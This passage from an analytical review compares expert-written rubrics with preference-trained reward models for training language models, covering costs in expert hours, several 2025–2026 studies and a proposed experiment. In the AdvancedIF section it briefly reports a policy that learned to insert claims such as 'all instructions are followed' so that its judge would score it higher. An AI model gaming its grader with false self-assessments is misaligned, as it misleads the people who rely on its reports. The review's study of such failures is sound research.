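Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight AI judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by applying rubrics. GPT-5.4's win rate was 59.9% with preferences and 42.7% with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 89.0% and 46.5%. Both rubric rates are below 50%, so these two judges tended to give the higher-level document the lower score.

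GPT-5.4 often failed to score excellent work above intermediate work, largely because of deductions. The excellent documents were longer and earned more positive points on average (10.3, compared with 9.4 for intermediate work), but they also lost more points to deductions (3.0, compared with 1.9). Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put excellent work above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The deductions may have caught real errors that the lawyers missed, or GPT-5.4 may have penalized harmless extra material.

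The AI results matter for training, where a model applies the rubrics. A reward based on these rubrics would do little to encourage the kind of work that the instructions called excellent. But the researchers did not train a policy on either kind of judgment, and differences between a policy's own responses may not resemble those between Claude's three levels. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each kind of judgment and testing both on new tasks.

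### Marking passages instead of only choosing

Preference labels give little information for the reading they require, so another approach is to ask annotators for more feedback once they have read the responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in two responses, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response. The responses were long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and papers on AI.

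The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, against 419 seconds for the choice alone. It added only 36 seconds, or 9%, because the annotators already had to read both responses and decide what was wrong with them. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response. A language model then rewrote each response one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers treated each new version as better than the one before. Each original pair therefore yielded about 10.4 preference pairs, 9.4 from the rewrites and one from the original choice.

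The break-even example for 3,500 rubrics also used 419 seconds per label, but wrongly attributed that time to the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. At the lawyers' median of about 115 seconds, the 1,750 hours of rubric writing would cover about 55,000 single labels instead of 15,000. The break-even for a reward model that needed 5,000 labels would fall from about 1,200 half-hour rubrics to about 320, and for one that needed 100,000 labels, from about 23,000 to 6,400. The 419-second figure may still be a better guide for careful reading of long documents.

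#### Are the extra pairs independent?

Counting pairs makes the method look more than nine times as fast as choosing, but the pairs are not independent. All the edits to one response come from the same annotator and the same original text, and consecutive versions share most of their wording. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. Nobody checked that each version was better than the last, and they note that a partly edited response could be worse than the original if its style became inconsistent.

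The annotators provided more information than a plain choice would. Picking one reason from the list of 19 for disliking a passage could provide up to 4.2 bits, and marking the passage's location adds more. It is unclear how much of this information reflects shared standards. When several annotators worked on the same responses, they agreed moderately on which response was better but almost never on the exact passages and reasons. The researchers argue that annotators may have noticed different faults that the others would accept as real, but they did not ask the annotators to check each other's marks.

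#### Did training improve?

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the resulting responses on 40 new prompts. They converted the 263 comparisons into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 |
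| Choices between two original responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original response and its final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Step-by-step edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| All step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all the step-by-step edits would be expected to beat the one trained on plain choices about 73% of the time. Almost all of that gain came from the kind of pair. Cutting the number of pairs to match the plain choices lowered the rating by only 14 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 48% against the full version. Using more than four times as many pairs therefore produced little or no measurable improvement, as one would expect if the extra pairs repeated much of the same information.

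The two groups differed in more than the type of feedback. The edited pairs trained a model that had first learned to imitate the final versions, while the plain choices trained the original model. The researchers also used a different training method for each group, choosing whichever worked best. Imitation alone didn't improve the original model, which scored 1377 afterward, so the different starting point probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The human result is also only just outside the range of chance, since the confidence interval for the difference between plain choices and the best method runs from 4 to 247 points.

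An automatic judge gave a similar order on 138 prompts, with 1376 for plain choices and 1629 for all the step-by-step edits. The policy was small, and most of the questions didn't require a specialist. A doctor might have to look up a dose before marking it as wrong, which would add more than 36 seconds. However, the annotators read two responses to produce two sets of marks. CH-Wang and colleagues propose marking only one response, which would let a doctor skip the second reading, but they did not test whether this works as well.

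## Reinforcement learning with rubrics compared with preference-trained reward models

The lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues ranked documents more accurately by comparing them than by applying rubrics, but nobody trained a policy on those judgments. Most training experiments from 2025 and 2026 favored rubrics, but few included a reward model trained on preference labels. In those that did, language models wrote the rubrics and sometimes also chose the preferred responses. The results are mainly evidence about which kind of reward trains a better policy, and much weaker evidence about whether an expert such as a doctor should spend time writing rubrics or labeling preferences.

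### Checklists against existing reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with AI models. A model about ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the 130,000 checklists. It first read several responses of uneven quality to each prompt, then listed the ways a response could fail. The same model scored the smaller model's responses on each item. If a program could also check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, the item's score was the average of the two results.

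The experiment compared the checklists with two existing reward models, Skywork (then among the highest-ranked) and the smaller ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge rating responses without a checklist. Every version used DPO on fixed pairs of responses, so the experiment tests which method is best at picking the better response. It doesn't test GRPO's repeated sampling and scoring.

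| Benchmark | What it measures | Starting model | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following format rules | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | share of requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | responses that meet every constraint | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | win rate on general requests | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
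| AlpacaEval | win rate on general requests | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |

The IFEval column averages four scores. The printed average for Skywork is 76.0, but the four scores average 76.4.

Only checklist training improved on the starting model in every row. However, Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led after adjusting for length (41.5 against 37.1), and was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. The paper's title is therefore broader than its results. The 1.3-point gain on IFEval is also small, and the researchers warn that slight differences on that benchmark are probably noise.

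Each method did best on the benchmarks that most resembled its own reward, which explains part of this pattern. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets a list of requirements, as a checklist reward does. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test which response is better overall, the same judgment a reward model learns to predict.

The judge used with the checklists was also larger than either reward model, but size alone doesn't explain the gains. Policies trained with the same judge but no checklist scored below the starting model on all five benchmarks. Checklist quality also mattered. When the large model wrote checklists from the prompt alone, the FollowBench score was 72.8, compared with 75.3 when it also read responses, and the IFEval score fell slightly below the starting model's.

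#### Better ranking, mixed training results

The researchers also tested the rewards on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Checklist scores picked the better response in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs, 80.7% of difficult ones and 88.5% of reasoning pairs, but only 71.4% of safety pairs. Skywork scored 89.9% on difficult chat, 98.1% on reasoning and 93.0% on safety. The checklists in this test were based on the prompt alone, so the better kind of checklist might have scored higher.

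Skywork ranked responses more accurately than the checklist judge but was less consistent when used for training. For example, a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", and two responses both provided one. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's scores would push the policy toward one wording over the other for reasons unrelated to the request.

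*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar split. A Skywork reward model averaged 90.3 on three ranking benchmarks, against 87.2 for the paper's rubric method and 87.0 for an ordinary judge without rubrics. On precise instructions in one of the benchmarks, the rubric method scored 81.9 and Skywork 64.1. On safety, Skywork led 96.7 to 72.4, helped by a separate set of safety preferences in its training data. A medical team worried mainly about dangerous advice should be cautious about relying on machine-written checklists alone.

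Rubric methods have the advantage that a team can improve them by switching to a stronger judge. With no new labels, *Open Rubric System* averaged 84.9 on ranking benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 89.4 with a 235-billion-parameter judge.

### Physician rubrics against judge scores

Gunjal and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with expert-written rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. In some versions of the experiment, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the rubrics instead.

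| Training signal | What the training used besides the prompt | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | nothing | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | reference answers | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics | nothing | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics | reference answers | 35.9% |

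No row includes a reward model trained on preference labels. Physicians' rubrics scored 10.9 points higher than plain ratings, which shows that criteria helped this judge, but not that writing them is a better use of a physician's time than choosing between responses.

Physicians' rubrics and machine-written rubrics based on reference answers did about equally well. The 1.1-point difference is probably noise, since the paper also reports 37.2% for what appears to be the same machine-written setup. In a separate test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers reached 34.2%, 0.6 points below the physicians' result. Rubrics from o3-mini reached 32.4%, so the choice between the two models mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and physicians.

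The reference answers may be expert work. For their ranking test, Gunjal and colleagues used answers that practitioners had approved. If the training runs used similar answers, the machine-written rubrics in the last row draw on physicians' knowledge and time. The table would then also show that how a team uses an answer can matter more than the answer's quality, since imitating expert answers gave 20.4% and turning reference answers into rubrics gave 35.9%.

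#### A test that resembles the training

HealthBench also uses rubrics, so training on rubrics closely resembles the test, particularly since GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. Rubric training may therefore look better on HealthBench than it would to a patient or physician.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubric training on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A policy trained on about 20,000 science questions with machine-written rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings. In a separate medical run, the corresponding gain on HealthBench, which is graded with rubrics, was up to 31%. The two runs differ in subject as well as test, so the gap between the gains doesn't measure how much HealthBench favors rubrics, but the smaller gain is the safer guide to what rubrics add outside rubric-based tests.

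Other studies give mixed evidence on the value of experts' criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that a policy trained on 7,034 medical questions did better with physician-edited rubrics than with the unedited drafts. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that adding criteria during training, based on differences between pairs of responses, improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Human rubrics may miss faults that appear only once the policy changes.

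*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 expert-curated examples raised a policy's score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions, by 8.4 points. The paper argues that rubrics are more informative than overall preferences because a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a very different reward from one that meets 15. However, a preference-trained reward model also gives different scores to good and mediocre responses. The paper compares its results only with earlier work on machine-written rubrics, and calls that comparison "suggestive rather than controlled" because the models and training methods differed.

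### Both rewards on the same prompts

An appendix to *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports reward-model and rubric runs on the same 5,000 medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model, GPT-4.1, supplied both the rubrics and the preferences.

The win rate below is the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 judged the policy's answer better than the answer from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. "Strong" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "varied" pairs came from a pool of 16 leading models.

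| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Reward model, pairs from the starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics revised after one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics revised after four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
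| Rubrics revised after four strong, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone matched the reward model on HealthBench but had a lower win rate. Rubrics outperformed the reward model only after GPT-4.1 had compared strong responses and revised its criteria, and their advantage grew with each improvement in those responses. The best rubrics beat the best reward model by almost 5 points on HealthBench.

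A one-point difference means little here, because the paper reports HealthBench scores of both 0.300 and 0.309 for what appears to be the same policy, which was trained to imitate Gemini's answers. The 5-point lead is large enough to take seriously. The HealthBench score is again more convincing than the win rate, which is based on GPT-4.1's judgments.

The reward model was at a disadvantage against the best rubrics because it learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, while Skywork AI's researchers recommend about 100,000 human labels for a general model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have trained successful reward models on stronger models' responses with up to 20 million examples, but argue that data on that scale is hard to find in fields such as healthcare. This is a fair point, since a specialist team would probably face the same shortage.

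Their experiment used the same number of prompts for both methods, which would have required very different amounts of expert time. If doctors had done GPT-4.1's work at the speeds in the break-even examples, labeling 5,000 pairs would have taken 160 to 580 hours, and writing 5,000 rubrics would have taken 2,500 hours before any revision. In 2,500 hours, they could have labeled 21,000 to 78,000 pairs, at least four times as many as the on-policy reward model received. Whether that would have closed a 5-point gap is unknown.

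The appendix has no version in which a person supplied either signal, and follow-up work has concentrated on better machine-written rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three small policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. On one of them, its method beat the strongest rival, Zhang and colleagues' method, by 6.57% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for length.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports much less favorable results for Zhang and colleagues' method. With that method's rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter policy's reward rose by only 10% to 20% during training, against 150% to 160% with the researchers' own. These percentages are hard to compare, because each policy's reward came from a different set of rubrics, and a rubric that gives low scores at first leaves more room for a percentage gain. The policy's scores on HealthBench's harder questions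 are better evidence, and there the new rubrics led on every aspect that the researchers highlight, including a gain of 5.5 points in accuracy.

### One rubric from about 100 graded examples

Experts did take part in a study at the investment company Vanguard. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite a user's question as a one-line search query. A search system, which stayed the same throughout, then used the query to look for passages containing the answer.

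The experts graded about 100 pairs of a question and a rewritten query. For each, they gave a score of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the search results answered the question, and scored the query itself on four points. The team turned these judgments into one rubric for every prompt:

- preserves what the user wants to know (weight 0.35)
- keeps the important names, dates and terms (0.25)
- adds terms that make the search more specific (0.25)
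- is a single clean query (0.15)

A frozen judge scored each new query on these criteria, and the team combined the result with an automatic measure of search quality:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{search}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

$R_{\text{search}}$ is higher when passages with the answer appear nearer the top of the results, and lower when the rewritten query drops the question's key words or is badly formed. $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the weighted score on the experts' rubric, and the team tried giving it 15%, 30% or 45% of the total weight.

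Training used 79,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset, with 8 rewritten queries per question. The judge therefore applied the rubric to about 632,000 queries in one pass, or more than 6,000 for every pair the experts graded. A prompt-specific rubric can't be reused nearly that often.

| Method | Answer in top 3 results | Answer in top 10 results | Groups with differing rewards |
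|---|---|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Reward of 1 or 0 for finding the answer | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Graded search reward | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Graded search reward plus experts' rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% | 43.9–44.6% |

The last column shows the share of groups, measured before training, in which the eight queries didn't all earn the same reward. Adding the rubric raised that share by only about 3 points but brought nearly all the improvement in search results over using the unchanged question. The team concludes that a graded reward keeps training going and the experts' criteria steer it in a useful direction.

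The headline gain of 6 percentage points is measured against the policy with the 1-or-0 reward, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. Compared with the unchanged question, the gain is about 2 points for the top three results and 0.6 for the top ten. Bansal and colleagues ran each setting once, but all three rubric weights gave similar results on 9,000 test questions, so the 2-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

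The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the details of the search measure. When the team trained on the top ten results and tested on the top three, the policy with only the search reward scored 3.0 points lower than one trained on the top three. With the rubric added, the loss was at most 0.4 points. Two other judge models not used in training gave slightly higher ratings to answers based on the rubric-trained policies' searches.

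Bansal and colleagues don't report how long the grading took. At one to five minutes per pair, it would have taken about 2 to 8 hours, plus the time to write and check the rubric. Two points is a good gain for perhaps a day or two of expert work. But the test questions covered general knowledge, not finance, and a four-line rubric for search queries is much easier to write than one for a bicarbonate dose. The team also used the experts' grades to check the judge and took examples from them for the judge's instructions. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the experts.

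The study did not include a preference-trained reward model. One hundred graded queries would probably have been too few to train one, which is a reason to use a shared rubric when a team has only a few expert hours.

### Blind comparisons by people

Blind human comparison avoids the problem of scoring rubric-trained policies with rubrics. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared two models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained in simulated patient encounters in 87.6% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 10.3%, with the rest tied. This is strong evidence that the training produced answers clinicians like. But the baseline was a general-purpose model, so the result doesn't show whether the rubric-based reward worked better than another reward would have in the same simulations.

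*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also included a blind check, on 150 examples, but again compared a trained policy with its own starting point. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators with research experience judged 30 pairs of reports from two trained research agents of the same size. The rubric-trained agent won 12, lost 8 and tied 10. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 20 decided pairs would happen about half the time. Thirty pairs were too few to detect a modest difference, and the agents differed in more than their rewards.

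A blind comparison of policies trained on rubrics and policies trained on preference labels would be more useful. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have lacked rubrics and preference labels from the same experts on the same tasks. Their data fill part of that gap, but the lawyers applied finished rubrics and didn't write them. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics from human preferences, which combines the two signals rather than comparing them.

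### Why the results don't give a gain per expert hour

The experiments record very little expert time. The table shows where each side's judgments came from.

| Experiment | Source of the criteria | Expert hours for criteria | Source of the competing reward | Expert hours for competing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist study | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0 | Skywork and ArmoRM, trained earlier on other data | not reported |
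| Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics | HealthBench physicians | not reported | GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 0 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, machine-written rubrics | o3-mini, with reference answers | not reported | GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0 | reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices | 0 |
| Bansal and colleagues | about 100 expert-graded examples | not reported | automatic search measures | 0 |

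A zero in the table leaves out the people whose earlier work made the language model capable of writing criteria. It also hides an important practical point. If a machine can write a rubric for nothing, the useful question is how much better the policy becomes when an expert gets involved. Write $Q(H)$ for the quality of a policy whose training used $H$ expert hours. The gain per hour is

$$\frac{Q(H) - Q(0)}{H}$$

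where $Q(0)$ is the quality of a policy that the team trained in the best way available without an expert.

The estimated gain per expert hour depends heavily on the choice of $Q(0)$. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the 3,500 physician-written rubrics added 10.9 points over plain ratings from a judge, 2.8 over o3-mini's rubrics written without reference answers, and 0.6 over GPT-4o's rubrics, a difference that could easily be noise. If writing the physicians' rubrics took 1,750 hours, as guessed earlier, those gains come to 0.62, 0.16 and 0.03 points per 100 hours. All three rates depend on that guess and on single training runs. The experiment didn't include preference labels, so there is no matching figure for them.

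### An experiment with equal hours

A better test would give the same experts equal time to write rubrics and to label preferences, train copies of the same policy on the results, and have other experts judge the responses blind. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It could be small, like the following version, which uses 200 hours per method and a single medical specialty.

The team picks 400 questions. Doctors write a rubric for each in half an hour, which takes 200 hours in total. In another 200 hours they label between 1,700 and 6,300 pairs of responses, or 4 to 16 per question, depending on whether a pair takes 419 or 115 seconds. The policy being trained should write the responses, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results from a reward model trained only on another model's responses.

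In the equal-hours experiment, each doctor spends half the time writing rubrics and half labeling preferences. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians gave blind preferences first and later edited the rubrics for individual cases, so that the earlier task would familiarize them with typical errors. Here, that order would make the rubrics quicker to write, because the doctors would do some of the reading during the labeling hours. One doctor should therefore write a question's rubric while others label its pairs, and half of the doctors should start with each task.

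A count of expert hours has to cover everything the team pays for, including training, review, corrections and discarded work. CH-Wang and colleagues logged the time for each item but left out extreme values to limit the effect of breaks. That is sensible for estimating typical labeling speed, but removing unusually long items from a budget could hide the difficult cases, which take the most expert time.

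Both methods start from the same policy and use GRPO with the same group size. The reward model should also start from the same model that serves as the rubric judge, since otherwise one side might benefit from a model with more medical knowledge. Training each version at least three times would show how much the results vary by chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this for its main comparison, and also uses different models for training rewards and evaluation.

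The experiment also needs two policies trained without any expert time, one with machine-written rubrics and the other with a reward model trained on machine-chosen preferences. These give $Q(0)$ for each method. A policy trained with DPO on the doctors' labels could be added without taking more of their time.

The choice of training prompts could determine the result. Training both policies on only the 400 questions keeps the comparison simple, but it removes the reward model's main advantage, which is that it can score answers to new questions. The team should run the preference version a second time with several thousand additional questions that no doctor has seen. If it outperforms the rubric version only with the extra questions, that would be a reason to choose labels for products with varied questions and rubrics for narrow ones.

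For the evaluation, doctors who did none of the earlier work compare the policies' answers to new questions, in random order and without knowing which policy produced each one. If one policy's answers are truly better 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 419 seconds each, those comparisons would take about 23 hours. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 780 comparisons and 91 hours.

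Blind preference isn't a neutral test either, because it resembles preference labeling just as HealthBench resembles rubric training. It may also favor longer answers, as the lawyers' choices did. The team should report how often the longer answer won and have the evaluators mark any dangerous or false statements as they read.

The two policies need to be compared with each other, and each with its own no-expert version. These three sets of comparisons would take about 70 hours. Including the 400 hours for training data, the total is about 470 expert hours, roughly a sixth of the time spent building the ResearchRubrics benchmark. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the experts would cost $47,000.

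The team could also train on random quarters and halves of the data to see the results for 50 and 100 hours, since the better method may depend on how much expert time is available. This would require no new rubrics or labels, only more expert time for evaluation. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels might be too inaccurate to help, then improve quickly with more labels. Rubrics might help from the first few dozen questions, then add less as new questions come to resemble the old ones. The 400 questions in this design come from one specialty, so legal or financial documents would need a separate experiment.

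## Ways to combine criteria, labels and machine-written rubrics

A team can split its expert hours between rubrics and labels. Experts can write rubrics for a sample of prompts, and a model trained on that sample can write the rest. Experts can also correct rubrics drafted by a model, or compare responses and have a model infer the criteria behind their choices.

These arrangements take expert time in two ways: a fixed amount $F$ before the machine takes over, and an amount $v$ for every training prompt. If the run has $P$ prompts and the judge scores $R$ responses per prompt, the expert time per scored response is

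$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\frac{F}{P} + v\right)$$

When experts write every rubric, $F$ is close to zero and $v$ is half an hour or more. A method that moves work from $v$ to $F$ saves expert time only if it is used on enough prompts to make up for the larger $F$.

### Experts write some rubrics and a model writes the rest

Meta has used this approach to train a model to follow complicated instructions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, describe a benchmark of that name and a training pipeline called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). Experts from the data company Surge wrote the benchmark's 1,645 prompts and their rubrics. RIFL uses three copies of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, as rubric writer, judge and policy:

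1. Experts write rubrics for "thousands" of prompts. The paper gives no exact number.
2. The team trains the rubric writer on these examples.
3. Experts grade responses one criterion at a time and give a reason for each verdict. The judge learns by imitating the gradings for about 5,000 prompts, then by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, where its reward is the share of its verdicts that match the experts'.
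4. The policy answers a new set of prompts. The rubric writer supplies the criteria, the judge scores the answers, and reinforcement learning raises the scores.

To test the rubric writer, the team had a language model match the rubric writer's criteria by meaning to those that experts had written for held-out prompts. Precision is the share of the rubric writer's criteria that the experts also wrote, and recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the rubric writer found. F1, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.639 before training to 0.790 after. If precision and recall were equal, the trained model missed about one expert criterion in five and added about as many of its own. The extra criteria could still be sensible, but RIFL rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, so a single wrong one could deny the reward to every good answer.

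The judge's agreement with experts, also measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so training on the experts' gradings brought Meta's judge about level with an existing model. A large developer may still want its own judge, but a smaller team could probably do without the gradings.

He et al. give only examples of the judge's effect on the policy. With the untrained judge, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which the judge accepted as true. They trained the judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against verbose self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence.

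On AdvancedIF, the share of the policy's responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The score on MultiChallenge, another team's benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, and the score on IFEval barely changed. The smaller gain on MultiChallenge is the better guide to how much of the improvement carries over to other tests, because Surge supplied both the training prompts and the AdvancedIF test, and AdvancedIF uses the same all-or-nothing scoring as the reward.

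All-or-nothing rewards also did better than partial credit, which reached 53.6%. The team suspects that partial credit, though it should carry more information, also includes more of the judge's mistakes. The paper reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%, so it probably did worst.

It is unclear how much of the 6.7 points came from the experts' rubrics, because the team compared the trained policy with its starting point, not with a policy trained on rubrics from the untrained rubric writer. Instruction following is also a favorable case, because most of the criteria are already in the prompt. When a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, the model only has to turn the request into a checklist. But the 150 mEq dose isn't in the bicarbonate question, and a few thousand rubrics on other medical questions would teach a model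 what a good rubric looks like but not this dose.

The pipeline didn't reduce $v$ to zero either, because Surge's writers produced the training prompts by hand. A team that already had real questions wouldn't need to do this. If "thousands" means 3,000 rubrics at half an hour each, $F$ is 1,500 hours. Grading 19,000 responses at three minutes each would add 950 hours. The half hour and the three minutes are both guesses.

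### Experts correct machine drafts

Some rubrics require almost no expert work on each prompt. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search or a file system, to refuse or avoid harmful actions. They defined four dimensions (safe choice of tools, safe inputs to the tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness) and a set of templates, such as "must call tool *t*". GPT-5.1 filled in the templates to write a rubric for each of 2,353 tasks. Each rubric scored 24 attempts, 8 in each of three passes through the tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

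| Training | Average risk | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Reward from simple rules | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Reward from a safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 |
| DPO on pairs chosen with the rubrics | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| Imitation of safe examples | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| GRPO with rubrics | 15.9 | 79.5 |

DPO and GRPO used the same rubrics. For DPO, the team sampled 12 responses per task and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. DPO did much worse, which suggests that rubrics are more useful when they score fresh responses throughout training. On the larger Qwen3-14B, rubrics beat simple rules by only 1.6 points of risk, so their advantage may depend on the model.

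Templates work here because a program can check almost every criterion from the tools the agent used and what it sent to them. Only refusals need a judge model. No template lets a program check whether a dose is safe, so a doctor still has to correct medical drafts.

Comparing human and machine rubrics on the same prompts suggests how much correcting the machine rubrics could add. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports two separate training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics, with an average of 18 criteria each, and one on 1,500 general prompts. The first two score columns come from the expert run and the others from the general run.

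| Training signal | Expert questions | GPQA-Diamond | General prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7 | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge's overall rating | 36.7 | 34.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| o3-mini's rubrics | 37.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria added in training | 41.5 | 38.1 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

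Human rubrics led to scores 2.1 points higher than o3-mini's rubrics did on the expert questions, which the judge graded with human rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, scores were 0.4 points lower with human rubrics. If correcting a machine-written draft made it as good as a human rubric, a team could expect gains of roughly this size. Writing the 1,864 rubrics at half an hour each would take about 930 hours, a gain of 0.23 points on the expert questions per 100 hours. Rubrics with 18 criteria probably took longer than half an hour.

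Correcting a drafted rubric takes less expert time than writing one only if the expert can trust most of the draft. Suppose a model drafts the bicarbonate rubric from a reference answer that wrongly recommends the full 780 mEq. The criteria would agree with each other and with the reference, so a doctor could notice the error only by working out the dose again, which is the slowest part of writing the rubric. The draft may therefore be sound only if a clinician has checked the reference answer, which may have happened for Gunjal and colleagues' machine-written rubrics.

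The published hours don't show how long correcting and writing take for the same prompt, but if correcting took 10 minutes and writing took 30, $v$ would fall by two thirds. The correction time would recur with every new prompt, unlike the time spent on a seed set.

#### A model extends the experts' rubrics

In the last row of the table, experts wrote the first version of each rubric and a model extended it during training. For each prompt, the current policy and an earlier version of it each produced eight responses. o3-mini compared them in eight pairs, listed differences that the existing rubric didn't cover, and turned these into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it had about eight new criteria per prompt. No person labeled the pairs or approved these criteria, which the judge used alongside the experts' own.

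On AlpacaEval, the additions raised the score by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjustment for length, so much of the apparent gain came from longer answers. The gains of about two points on the expert questions and GPQA-Diamond are easier to trust.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that a complete rubric exists and the experts wrote only part of it. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the complete rubric would push the policy, and $g_R$ the direction in which the written part pushes it. Then

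$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le C\,\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria and $C$ depends on the policy. Each correct addition tightens the limit on the error. The result assumes that every criterion in use belongs in the complete rubric, so it gives no protection against a bad addition.

In one published example, a chemist asks for an economical way to make a certain ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. The expert's rubric penalizes specific chemical mistakes, such as forming a six-membered ring from too few carbon atoms. The model's additions ask for reaction temperatures and yields, safety advice at each step, concise writing and one consistent language. Apart from the safety advice, most of them would suit almost any synthesis question, so a chemist can leave such points to a model and spend the time on the chemistry. However, a second list of additions for the same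 question is about protecting human neurons, an unrelated topic. This is probably a mistake in preparing the figure, but a judge would have applied those criteria anyway, so someone should read the additions first.

### Experts label pairs and a model infers the criteria

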